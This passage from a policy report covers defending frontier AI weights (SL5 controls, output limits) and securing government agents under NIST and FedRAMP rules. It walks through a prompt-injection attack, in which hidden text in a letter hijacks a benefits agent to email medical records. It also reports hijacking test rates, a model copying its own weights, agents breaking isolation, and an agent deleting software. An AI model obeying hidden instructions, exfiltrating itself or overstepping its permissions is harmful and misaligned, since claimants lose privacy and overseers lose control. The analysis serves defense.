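
Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force have already drafted an overlay to defend against the most dangerous attackers. The task force is a nonprofit project founded in March 2025. Its contributors include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though the draft notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding they need it.

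The draft defines the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of published research, working for years with up to $1 billion. It adapts 43 controls from ten families of NIST requirements. The set is incomplete because the task force began with buildings, chips, and vetted, trained staff, which take the longest to arrange. Later versions will add most of the controls in existing high-security baselines and explain how they relate to IL6. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an earlier attempt, started from IL6, changed some selections, and added new controls. Users could also select extra controls for particular concerns, such as dishonest construction firms or an AI model that acts as an insider.

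Under the March draft, a company would develop its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", each within a single building. The rooms would meet the government's standards for handling its most sensitive intelligence, with radio shielding, interlocking doors and no wireless devices. Only the most thoroughly vetted employees could enter without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

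Two of the controls show how the draft changes NIST's requirements.

**Authorized software (CM-7(5)).** NIST's text requires an organization to identify the programs it allows, block all others and review the list at an interval it chooses. The control is already in NIST's moderate baseline, but an organization could satisfy it with a list that allows many programs. In an enclave, every piece of code would have to be tested with a state attacker in mind and then cryptographically signed. Researchers could not write and run code interactively in the enclave. They could experiment more freely elsewhere on the closed network, where AI models could also run their own experiments in confined environments, without direct access to the weights.

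**Hardware-enforced separation (SC-49).** This NIST control requires hardware to keep security domains apart and leaves the organization to name the domains. None of NIST's three baselines includes it. The SL5 draft names the accelerator and its host as the domains. The accelerator would control which parts of its memory the host could read, even if an attacker had full control of the host. If the weights were also encrypted on the way in and out, they would be readable only inside the accelerator.

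The third control that matters most for theft, SC-7(10), would limit how much data can leave.

### How a data limit stops a theft

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. An intruder who can send out ten gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for a data center, can steal them in about 13 minutes, and a security team could easily miss the theft. If the hardware lets out only one gigabyte a day, the same theft takes 1,000 days, and by then the vendor would have replaced the model many times.

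Unlike monitoring, the limit works even if nobody notices the intruder. It also allows useful work. If the benefits agency had 5,000 caseworkers and the model sent each of them 50 pages of text a day, at about 3,000 bytes a page, the total would be three-quarters of a gigabyte a day. A separate copy of the model for the agency could therefore operate within the limit.

A public chatbot could not operate under such a low limit. Sending one page a day to each of 100 million users would require 300 gigabytes of output a day, and a limit that high would let a thief remove the weights in a little over three days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the weights are much larger than the output the company needs to send, and they have not settled on specific limits. A company could reduce the output by discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer.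 But a thief can shrink the weights, for example by storing each number in four bits instead of 16, which would cut the 1,000 days to 250 and might not make the model much worse.

The limit doesn't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a drive, or a competitor from training an imitation on the model's answers, a method known as distillation. It also creates a problem for developers that train one model across several sites, because they have to move far more than a gigabyte a day between sites. The SL5 draft would require them to move this data on encrypted drives, which the task force admits could make such training impractical.

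SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent data from leaking out and to test its defenses at an interval it chooses. NIST's low, moderate and high baselines all omit this control. FedRAMP's high baseline under Rev5 adds it, and IL6 should inherit it from there. But the control sets no limit on outgoing data. NIST suggests methods such as monitoring for unusual traffic and disconnecting networks that staff don't need, so a provider could meet the requirement with good detection software and a ten-gigabit connection. A separate RAND list of controls for weights covers encryption, access and isolation, but it doesn't limit outgoing data either. RAND's 2024 scale introduces such a limit at SL4.

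### Why SL5 does not suit a hosted service

A model on a network with no outside connections cannot answer the benefits agency's caseworkers. The SL5 draft is mainly for a company whose models do much of its AI research and which may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Such a company could still sell access to weaker models on ordinary servers, or release its strongest model once a theft would matter less.

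FedRAMP therefore could not simply adopt the draft as a higher class for hosted models. Mitch and colleagues' plan requires SL5 for classified work. Under that plan, a developer that followed the draft might have to deliver the weights to the government on a physical drive, because it could not connect its network to the government's.

The draft also depends on methods that do not exist yet or that companies cannot use. It requires companies to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but according to the draft itself, the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. Companies can interview an applicant's references but cannot search government intelligence files, so the task force leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. The task force also asks whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify that its buildings meet the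 standard.

Another gap is defense against the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy its own weights as an insider threat, but they leave specific defenses to later versions of their draft. They expect the defenses against state attackers to help, and a limit on outgoing data would apply equally to a person and a model. The Hugging Face break-in, four months after the draft appeared, made this gap more urgent.

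### NIST's draft on AI data centers

NIST has begun work that would apply to many more companies. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft numbered SP 800-239, compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers. NIST already has a security overlay for supercomputers, so the comparison should show what further security AI data centers need. The draft responds to the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

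Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment into four zones, for user access, computing, storage and management. A model's weights sit in storage, move into the accelerators' memory and produce answers that leave through the access zone, so an assessor who checked only the storage would miss much of the risk.

According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, the draft treats the gateway that handles requests to a model as a critical point to monitor. It recommends confidential computing and human approval before a new model goes into service. It also discusses insiders, distillation, and attackers who intercept traffic between data centers during training. The draft thus covers many of the problems that Class D and IL6 leave to the provider.

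But the draft offers basic recommendations, not controls that an assessor could test. It leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to a related project, and those areas include several of the SL5 task force's longest-running jobs. NIST accepted comments until 25 September, and the guidance is voluntary for private companies. The law firm expects it to influence contracts eventually, as other NIST publications have. For now, it contains no requirements that the benefits agency's official could hold the vendor to.

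### Weights on classified networks

Under the agreements that eight companies signed with the Defense Department in May, the government may end up holding the weights. FedRAMP's rules don't help in that case, because FedRAMP covers only cloud services that handle unclassified information, and its assessment rules exclude software that a vendor delivers for an agency to install and run itself. FIPS 199 also excludes classified information and national security systems. On a classified network, the department relies on CNSSI 1253 and, for cloud services, its own impact levels.

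The developer gives up some control of its weights under either of two likely arrangements. A cloud company could run the model in a data center it built for classified work, and its administrators would control the servers. Or the department could install the weights on its own machines. RAND counts the second arrangement, where a separate organization runs the model, as one of five environments that need protection.

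Whoever holds the encryption keys can decrypt the weights. A developer would probably want to keep the keys and release them only to accelerators that can prove they are running approved software. The SL5 draft includes this kind of proof, called remote attestation. If the network has no outside connections, the developer cannot check the proof from its own offices. It would have to station cleared employees at the site or trust the department with the keys. The department would be unlikely to want military operations to depend on a key that a company could withhold during a dispute.

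They could divide the key so that neither side could use it alone. The SL5 draft suggests something similar within a company. It adapts AC-3(2), a control that requires two authorized people to approve a sensitive action, so that a specially vetted custodian would take part in any approval involving the weights. Splitting the key between a company and the military would protect the developer but slow urgent repairs.

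It is less clear who is responsible for a theft. The authorizing official's signature does not oblige the department to pay for the developer's loss or any harm the thief causes with the model. Section 1513 would place security duties on companies that store or host AI for the department. If the department's own staff run the servers, the contract would have to specify who investigates, who tells the developer and who pays. The duties to report weight theft that Congress has considered also fall mainly on developers.

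Disconnecting the network does not fully protect the weights either. RAND's 38 attack methods include gaining digital access to networks with no outside connection. It lists the Iranian nuclear program and several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. Some of those agencies lost hacking tools they had strong reasons to protect. An employee can also carry a terabyte of data on a pocket-sized drive. And whenever the developer supplies a new model, the department has to bring in a new drive or open some other route into the network.

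A thief may not need to attack the classified network to steal the model's weights. If the developer sells the same model to the public, there are also copies on commercial servers and in the developer's research cluster. Better protection for the government's copy helps only if that copy differs in some valuable way, perhaps because the department has trained it further on secret material. Otherwise, installing the model on the classified network adds another place from which the same weights could be stolen.

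### Whether government networks are safer than the laboratories

Defenders of existing approvals can reply that the government's classified networks are still safer than most AI companies' own systems, and the published evidence supports this. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's page at its nonprofit host, the Institute for Security and Technology, says that current best practice at frontier AI organizations does not reach SL5 and that companies will probably automate AI research before it does.

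Companies' public promises have been modest too. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 study, found in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had made no specific security commitment for a model that could make biological or chemical attacks more likely. These policies date from 2025, and companies may do more privately than they promise.

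The SL5 draft borrows heavily from government security practice. It uses the rules for intelligence facilities and models its vetting form on the one for security clearances. It also suggests that NSA-certified encryption equipment, which only the government and its contractors can get, may be preferable to commercial equipment. Moving a laboratory's research cluster to a site with IL6 protections would very likely make its weights safer.

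But agencies' approvals do not require the laboratory to do that. The reply shows that the government knows how to protect valuable secrets but applies that knowledge mainly to its own. Even its strictest rules would need additions to cover accelerators and outgoing data. Nevo goes further, arguing that no existing facility or security plan could allow full use of a frontier model while defending it against a capable state determined to steal it.

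### A national program to reach SL5

Nevo proposes that the White House lead a two- to three-year program to close this gap. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, would fund better ways to check and rewrite insecure software. Other agencies would help companies vet staff and share the government's methods of protecting chips against tampering. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would run test attacks on important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and deception, and companies would have to fix the weaknesses the agencies found.

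The program would also build secure data centers. The Defense Department or the Energy Department would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. If a developer discovered after training that its model was dangerous, it could move the model to one of these sites in an emergency. Full-scale centers would follow and would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with companies, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

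Nevo argues that preparing this way need not slow companies down, because they would not have to use the new protections until a model became important enough. This argument is persuasive for buildings and chips, which take years to produce, but less so for staff, since a company cannot quickly vet hundreds of researchers or teach them to work without interactive access to the weights. The emergency sites would also receive a model only after the developer had trained it somewhere less secure, where a spy might already have copied a checkpoint.

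## Can a system boundary contain an agent that uses tools?

A limit on outgoing data can keep a model's weights inside a building because the weights are large, but an agent can do harm with far less data. Under a limit of one gigabyte a day, the benefits agency's agent could still email 10,000 claimants' files, at 100 kilobytes each, to the wrong people. To contain the agent, the agency has to control what the agent does with its tools, and the existing controls rest on assumptions about who is using those tools.

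### One task under the existing controls

Suppose the agency gives its agent a fourth tool, which lets it email clinics for missing records through an outside service. A caseworker types "deal with this claim". The agent opens a doctor's letter that the claimant uploaded, looks up the claim in the case system, emails the clinic for a test result, and marks the claim as awaiting evidence. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue has a control for each step.

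| Step | Main control | What it requires | What it presumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the letter | Malicious code protection (SI-3) | Scan incoming files for harmful code | The danger is in code, not in ordinary sentences |
| Query the case system | Access enforcement (AC-3) | Allow only actions for which the account has permission | The account's owner chose the action |
| Call the email service | Boundary protection (SC-7) and information flow enforcement (AC-4) | Control traffic at the system's edge and let information move only along approved routes | The agency knows in advance what should travel along each route |
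| Write the record | Content of audit records (AU-3) | Log what happened, when, where, with what result and under which identity | The identity reveals who was responsible |

These assumptions are reasonable for conventional software. An ordinary program that requests test results would fill in a fixed template and take the clinic's address from a directory, but the agent writes its own message and may take the address from the letter.

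A stricter control, non-repudiation (AU-10), requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, took an action. NIST includes it only in the baseline for high-impact systems, so the benefits agency's moderate-impact system would not have it by default. Even with this control, the agency could prove that the agent was working for the caseworker but not that she wanted what the agent did.

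The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made a similar criticism in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It found gaps in four families of SP 800-53 controls: access, identification, audit and supply chain. The catalogue assumes an organization can trace each action to a specific actor, which becomes very difficult once agents create other agents.

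### Why prompt injection doesn't have to break access control

Now suppose an attacker has hidden a line of white text in the doctor's letter. It says that the missing result is in another claimant's file and that the clinic needs a copy of that file, and it gives the attacker's email address as the clinic's new one.

The malware scanner finds no code in the letter. The agent uses the caseworker's legitimate access to open the other file, then sends it through the approved email service over an encrypted connection. The log records a search, a message and a status change, all under valid accounts. A stranger receives someone's medical records even though every control worked as required.

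Access control determines whether an account may take an action. Prompt injection lets an attacker choose the agent's actions, and so benefit from the agent's permissions without holding them. Security engineers call a program tricked in this way a "confused deputy". The problem also occurs in older software, where the trick usually depended on a particular bug that a programmer could fix. A language model has no firm separation between instructions and data, and FDD cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as concluding that this may make prompt injection impossible to eliminate.

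The authorization boundary doesn't help much either, because the attack uses only approved connections. Reading outside letters, opening case files and sending email are each reasonable permissions for the agent, but together they give anyone who can submit a letter a way to have other people's records emailed out. An assessor who reviewed the connections one at a time could miss this.

An agent can also misuse its permissions without an attacker. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report about Kiro, an Amazon Web Services agent. Kiro purportedly decided that the best way to upgrade some software was to delete it and start again. It could do this without anyone's approval, and the resulting outage lasted 13 hours. FDD calls cases like this "authority failures", because the agent had permission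 to do something it should never have been able to do. FDD argues that most agent failures are of this kind, though it gives no count.

### What one success in a hundred means

Developers can train a model to ignore most injected instructions, but attackers can keep trying. Suppose each hostile document has an independent 1 in 100 chance of hijacking the benefits agency's agent. The chance that 200 such documents all fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 percent. For *n* documents that each succeed with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

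Two hundred hostile documents is not many for a large agency, which would receive that many in a year if it handled a million documents and one in 5,000 was hostile. With a more resistant model, on which 1 in 1,000 attacks succeeds, the chance of at least one hijack among the 200 falls to about 18 percent. At 1 in 10,000, it falls to about 2 percent.

The calculation assumes, not quite correctly, that every hostile document has the same chance of success and that the outcomes are independent. If an attacker sends 200 copies of one letter and the model always responds to that wording in the same way, the overall chance stays at 1 percent. An attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the letter could do better than 87 percent. The calculation also counts a hijack the same whether the agent reveals one address or alters a hundred claims, and it leaves out any safeguard that stops the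 agent's action afterwards.

Human caseworkers fall for fraudulent letters too, but a trick that fools one caseworker may not fool another. Every session of the agent runs the same model, so an attacker who finds a wording that works can expect it to work again.

### The government's hijacking tests

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to measure the success rate directly. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, workplace messaging and banking. In each test, the agent received a legitimate task and then came across data containing instructions for a malicious one. CAISI counted a hijack if the agent completed the malicious task.

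The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the simulated office tasks to write new attacks against this model, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about how an agency has set up its agent.

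The success rate rose because the attacks improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been one of the most resistant models on the benchmark, and a buyer who looked only at the 11 percent figure would have thought it much safer than it was.

CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent, but it varied widely by task. Attackers often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, which can enable many other attacks, but they seldom got it to steal large amounts of data. An agency that saw only the average could not tell which of these risks it was accepting.

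When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If each attempt had independently had a 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The 80 percent average means that at least one of the five tasks resisted repeated attempts much better than the 57 percent rate would predict.

These figures are dated because the model is two years old. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from early 2026, covers 13 frontier models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. They found at least one successful attack against every model, but with roughly 19,000 attempts per model, this does not show that hijacks are common.

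The models differed sharply in how many attacks worked on them, and the more capable ones were not always more resistant. Some attacks worked across many models and settings. Attacks that worked on a resistant model were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. The benefits agency could therefore reduce its risk by choosing a more resistant model, although an attacker could practice on a publicly available model before sending a letter.

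The contest predates the GPT-5.6 models that reached agencies in August 2026. Newer models may resist attacks better, but an agency cannot assume that a more capable model is also more resistant.

### Separate identities and narrower permissions

An agency can limit the consequences when a model follows the wrong instructions. Much of NIST's work on this concerns identity, meaning how a computer system recognizes who or what is making a request. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to apply existing identity standards to agents. Its questions include how to set least privilege for an agent when its actions "might not be fully predictable", how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has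 combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, gives some answers, drawing on comments on the concept paper. It warns that people often share their own passwords with agents. The agent can then do anything its user can, and other systems cannot tell the two apart. The paper recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The benefits agency's log would then name both the agent and the caseworker it was acting for.

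Permissions should also be narrow and short-lived. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, a program receives a token, a digital pass that it presents with each request. When the caseworker opens a claim, the agency's sign-in service could issue the agent a token that lets it read only that claim for ten minutes. If hidden text in the letter led the agent to request another claimant's file, the case system would refuse. The case system is ordinary software that does not process the letter, so the hidden text cannot change its decision.

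Many agents carry a permanent key that works for anyone who copies it, and NIST notes that developers often leave such keys in configuration files and logs. Newer standards allow more precise permissions, require a program to prove that it is the rightful holder of an access token, or reduce an agent's authority each time it delegates work to another. These measures limit the damage a hijacked agent can do and the usefulness of a stolen token.

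Human approval can stop an action that the permissions allow. The agency could let its agent read a claim freely but require a caseworker to approve any email that leaves the agency or any decision to stop a payment. Approval works best if the agency reserves it for serious or irreversible actions, because a caseworker who has approved 60 harmless emails in a morning may not read the next one carefully. NIST compares constant approval requests to an attack in which criminals send someone repeated sign-in prompts until the person taps "allow".

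AI companies are working on approved "flight plans" that would reduce the number of requests agents make. A caseworker might approve a plan to read one claim, write to the clinic on file and update the status, and software would block any other action. The plan would be safest if the agent wrote it before opening the letter, because text hidden in the letter could not influence it. But the agent often can't tell what a claim needs until it reads the letter, so some claims would require a second plan. Agents can also ask users for information during a task, and a hijacked agent might ask the caseworker for her password.

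Logs can help investigators connect an action to its cause. Booth and colleagues want organizations to link an agent's actions to its identity and to track where its prompts and data came from. For the benefits agency, a useful record would include the caseworker's request, the documents the agent had read, each tool it called, the token it used and the result. Investigators could then see that the agent had opened the doctor's letter just before it searched for another claimant's file. They couldn't be certain that the letter caused the search, because the log wouldn't show how the letter affected the model's output. Booth and colleagues also ask in the concept paper how agents might log their "intent", but an agent's account of why it acted could be wrong.

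The concept paper is an early step toward a practice guide and working examples that NIST plans to build from commercial products. The first project would cover agents that an organization runs itself, which includes the benefits agency's agent but not an outside agent that a claimant might use to send in evidence. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. By November, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center had released a summary of the comments and was taking feedback on a rolling basis.

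The identity project is part of a broader effort that NIST launched on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes work on industry standards and on open protocols that let agents and tools communicate, along with research into security and identity. The initiative's guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). They could make it easier for the benefits agency to buy compatible tools, but they don't give the agency's official any requirement to enforce.

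### What respondents asked NIST to change

In January 2026 CAISI also asked the public how to secure agents, through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), from the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reviewed more than 80 substantive responses and found that the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than create a parallel one. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

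That supports NIST's decision to keep its catalogue, although many respondents had reasons to prefer it. Large vendors have built their compliance programs around NIST's documents. Several companies that want a formal identity for each agent sell identity products. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that a company whose design became the NIST standard could gain a lasting advantage, even if the standard were voluntary, because agencies and insurers might start to require it.

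Perplexity, CrowdStrike and other respondents also argued that an agent needs at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model, a requirement the catalogue does not spell out. They did not consider a model's tendency to refuse bad instructions a sufficient control. Two think tanks cited research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defenses got past them more than 90 percent of the time.

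FDD asked NIST to finish the overlays for single and multiple agents first and to issue interim guidance, because agencies were already using agents. NIST has planned those overlays since 2025 but has not published them. FDD also wanted assessors to test agents for prompt injection before the first approval and again after significant updates.

Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the definitions of an incident in FISMA and in NIST's incident-response guide don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. The FISMA definition includes events that threaten information "without lawful authority" and violations of security policy. If the benefits agency's agent wrongly closed 50 claims using permissions it was supposed to have, staff might record the closures as a software error instead of a security incident.

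*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal civilian cybersecurity agency) released in October 2026, partly fills this gap. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. Actions that result from prompt injection do not meet this definition, because the attacker instructed them.

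The benefits agency would therefore have to find out why its agent had emailed a medical file before classifying the event. It would be a cyberattack if hidden text caused the agent to send the file, but it might be a control incident if the agent did so unprompted. Staff might not be able to tell which had happened without a record of what the agent had read. The practices are voluntary and mainly address companies that train and test agents, though they may also apply to organizations that deploy them.

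### How the Defense Department approved its agents

The Defense Department announced GenAI.mil, its shared AI service, on 9 December 2025 without waiting for any of this guidance. The service's first product was Google's Gemini for Government (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). On 10 March 2026, Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, introduced Agent Designer, which lets users build agents by describing what they want in ordinary language.

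The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* offered the tool to all three million personnel and said they would need "absolutely no coding experience". Users can give an agent several data sources, have it carry out multi-step tasks, and share it with their teams for immediate use. The department's examples include writing after-action reports, turning sensitive images into memos, and analysing financial data.

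An official told Breaking Defense that by mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, users had built over 103,000 agents and run them more than 1.1 million times. Users were therefore creating about 3,000 agents a day. On 26 June CDAO (2026) reported that over 1.6 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents in its first six months. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored in November, puts the total above half a million.

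According to Breaking Defense, the agents have an ATO at IL5. People were creating 3,000 new agents a day, so no official could have examined each one before use. The approval evidently covers the platform and, within its limits, whatever people build on it. This arrangement resembles a continuous ATO, except that the people building these agents may have no training in software or security.

The department has a reasonable case for this. The official said that the framework behind the authorization "defines clear operational boundaries", and another official praised the team that evaluates the safety and reliability of AI workflows. Many of the popular agents only draft routine documents, which a person is supposed to review. An agent that drafts a report from files its user can already read adds fairly little risk, much like the benefits agency's first use of its model. Individual approvals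 would also have prevented most people from building anything.

But an IL5 approval gives little information about what an agent may do with the data it can reach. The official's statement does not specify which tools an agent can call or whether it has its own identity. Sharing adds another problem, because a colleague who runs a shared agent relies on instructions that somebody else wrote. FDD cites a security firm's study that found 824 unauthorized or harmful add-ons among about 10,700 on ClawHub, a public marketplace for agent add-ons. The example shows how one person's agent can become a risk to many others, though a department whose users have identified themselves should do much better than an open marketplace.

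On 31 August the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to the service, both of which had also cleared IL5, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT version was approved after months of security testing. Users, however, need only minutes to build their own assistants with it for repeated tasks.

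### The case that tight permissions are enough

Many security engineers would reply that the benefits agency's trouble comes from poor permissions, not from the nature of agents. Under a zero-trust design, software checks every request, wherever it comes from, and grants only the access that request needs. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that least privilege, isolation and controls on an agent while it runs were the most common recommendation to NIST.

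This design would stop most of the attack in the doctor's letter and limit a hijack that could have exposed thousands of files to one claim. The agent's token would cover only that claim, so the agent could not open the other file. The email tool would accept only addresses from the agency's directory of clinics, so nothing would reach the attacker. An hourly cap on the number of records an agent could change would contain any mistakes that got through.

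The agency could go further by splitting the work between two models. The first would read the letter but have no tools, and would fill in only a few fixed fields, such as a date and a diagnosis code. Ordinary software would check those fields before passing them to the second model, which could update the claim but would never receive the hidden sentence. This design would be much harder to attack, but it would also miss anything important that didn't fit the fields, such as a doctor's note that the patient could not safely be left alone.

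FDD suggests deciding how strict to be with a method from Idaho National Laboratory, which starts with the outcomes an organization cannot accept and then removes every route to them. The benefits agency might decide that no agent should be able to stop payments to many people or send a medical file outside the agency without approval. It could write both rules into software without predicting how an attacker might trick the model.

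So the reply is right about the largest losses, but an agent can still do some harm within its permitted limits. A dishonest claimant could hide text in his own letter that makes the first model report the wrong diagnosis. The date and code would be valid, the agent would update the correct claim, and no rule would catch the error. CAISI's published tests measured how often models followed malicious instructions, not how much damage tight permissions would have prevented, so they don't show how much of the risk remains.

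The reply also depends on the barriers having no serious flaws. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so an operator's assurance that it has isolated an agent is not enough. NIST, NSA and CISA now advise developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They recommend running agents on temporary machines discarded after each task, and letting them reach only a strict list of network destinations through a gateway that staff monitor. The benefits agency could adopt all these measures, but it would need to test the barriers against an agent trying to get through them as well as against outsiders.

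Older systems may not support such narrow permissions. OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that agents need more detailed access decisions than current identity systems can reliably provide. For example, the benefits agency's case-file system may only let an account read every claim or none. The agency could put a gateway in front of it to check the agent's token and pass on only requests for the right claim. But the official responsible for the case-file system may have no budget for the gateway and no part in the decision to use an agent.

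## When does a changed model need a new approval?

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do, but the vendor can still replace the model that uses them. FedRAMP's rules almost never require a new approval for this. A vendor needs a new assessment only if a change is likely to move its whole service into a different certification class. For smaller changes, the vendor decides which type of change it is making and follows the notice rules for that type. Agencies sometimes hear about the change only after it happens.

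The agency's own ATO is a separate matter. Under Circular A-130, an official usually reopens an authorization when a change raises the risk above what the agency agreed to accept. The benefits agency's official could decide that a new model needs a new ATO, or that the existing one covers it.

### Why vendors no longer ask permission

Vendors used to need approval for most significant changes. Under the old process, which FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* keeps for reference, the vendor met with the authorizing official, described the likely effect on security and hired an assessor to write a test plan. The official had to approve the plan before the vendor could make the change. Afterwards the official reviewed the test results and could make the vendor fix any problems or return to the previous version.

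In an April 2025 draft, FedRAMP called this process a "devastating bottleneck" that raised costs and encouraged vendors to run separate, slower-moving versions of their products for the government. It argued that an official who approves a cloud service has already accepted that the vendor will keep improving it, and that no single agency should be able to block an improvement that other agencies could use. In its 2024 memorandum on FedRAMP, quoted in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, OMB had already called for a process that "does not require advance Government approval" but still keeps agencies informed.

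FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) opened the new process to all vendors in February and set a goal for most Rev5 providers to use it by the end of the year. The Consolidated Rules have since made it mandatory in stages.

### How FedRAMP sorts a change

The vendor first decides whether a change is "significant", which NIST defines as likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. If it is, the vendor follows FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), checking the change against four categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first that fits.

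| Category, in order | What belongs in it | Notice before the change | Notice after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class change | A change likely to move the whole service to another class | Needs a new assessment | Not applicable |
| Routine recurring | Regular upkeep and fixes | None | None |
| Transformative | A change with substantial potential risks that need in-depth assessment | Initial plans at least 30 business days ahead, final plans at least 10 | Within 5 business days of finishing, and again within 5 of completing the checks |
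| Adaptive | Everything else | None | Within 10 business days of finishing |

A notice must explain how the vendor classified the change, why it is making it and what difference customers will see. It must also include an analysis of the effect on the business or on security. The vendor can deliver the notice in any way it has documented, so the benefits agency may get an email or have to check the vendor's document store. In an emergency, the vendor can make even a transformative change first and send the notices later.

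In draft guidance from May 2025, FedRAMP made the vendor "solely responsible" for choosing the category. The vendor has a reason to prefer "adaptive", which saves it a six-week wait. FedRAMP trusts the vendor's choice by default, but it can ask to see the vendor's records of how it classified a change. As part of a corrective action plan or another agreement, FedRAMP can also make the vendor wait longer or seek approval.

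The order of the questions also favors lighter treatment, because a vendor that considers a change routine never has to ask whether it is transformative. The April 2025 draft told vendors to use the most serious category that probably applied, but the final rules have no such instruction.

### A new model under an old name

FedRAMP mentions AI in two of its examples. It classifies "adding models to existing approved AI services" as adaptive, provided that federal customer data does not reach any new service. It classifies a new AI capability as transformative if the capability "impacts federal customer data in a different way", for instance because the vendor trains on the data or sends it to another company.

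Neither example mentions replacing the weights behind an unchanged product name, which is what happened at the benefits agency. Customers can keep using the old model when a vendor adds a new one, but a replacement switches every caseworker to the new model whether or not anyone at the agency has looked at it.

A vendor can make a good case that replacing a model is still an adaptive change, because the agency's text goes to the same servers under the same encryption and contract. FedRAMP also treats replacing one component, such as a managed database, with an equivalent one as adaptive. The vendor might call the replacement routine, since that category includes normal improvements released in a regular development cycle. The routine label is harder to defend for a major new model, because FedRAMP defines "regularly" as at set intervals under a documented plan, and a routine change should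 not need an executive's approval. The label is more plausible for a small, unannounced adjustment to the weights.

One argument for classifying a model change as "transformative" is that it can alter the service's risk profile, which is one of FedRAMP's tests for that category. The risk profile changes if the new model is quicker to act without asking, or more likely to obey a sentence hidden in a doctor's letter. The comparison with a database is also weak. An engineer can check that two databases return the same records for the same query, but two models will answer many requests differently, and nobody can list all the differences in advance.

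A new model version usually seems "adaptive" if the service only summarizes documents, but it is often closer to "transformative" if an agent uses the model to change claims. The vendor sells the same service to both kinds of customer and may not know which tools each has connected. The draft guidance said that the same change could be transformative for one service and not for another, but it did not consider that the seriousness of a change could also vary between customers of the same service.

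### Five changes at the benefits agency

Suppose the vendor makes five changes over a year. FedRAMP has not ruled on these cases, so the likely categories below are an interpretation of its definitions and examples.

| Change | Does agency data go anywhere new? | Likely category | When the vendor must give notice |
|---|---|---|---|
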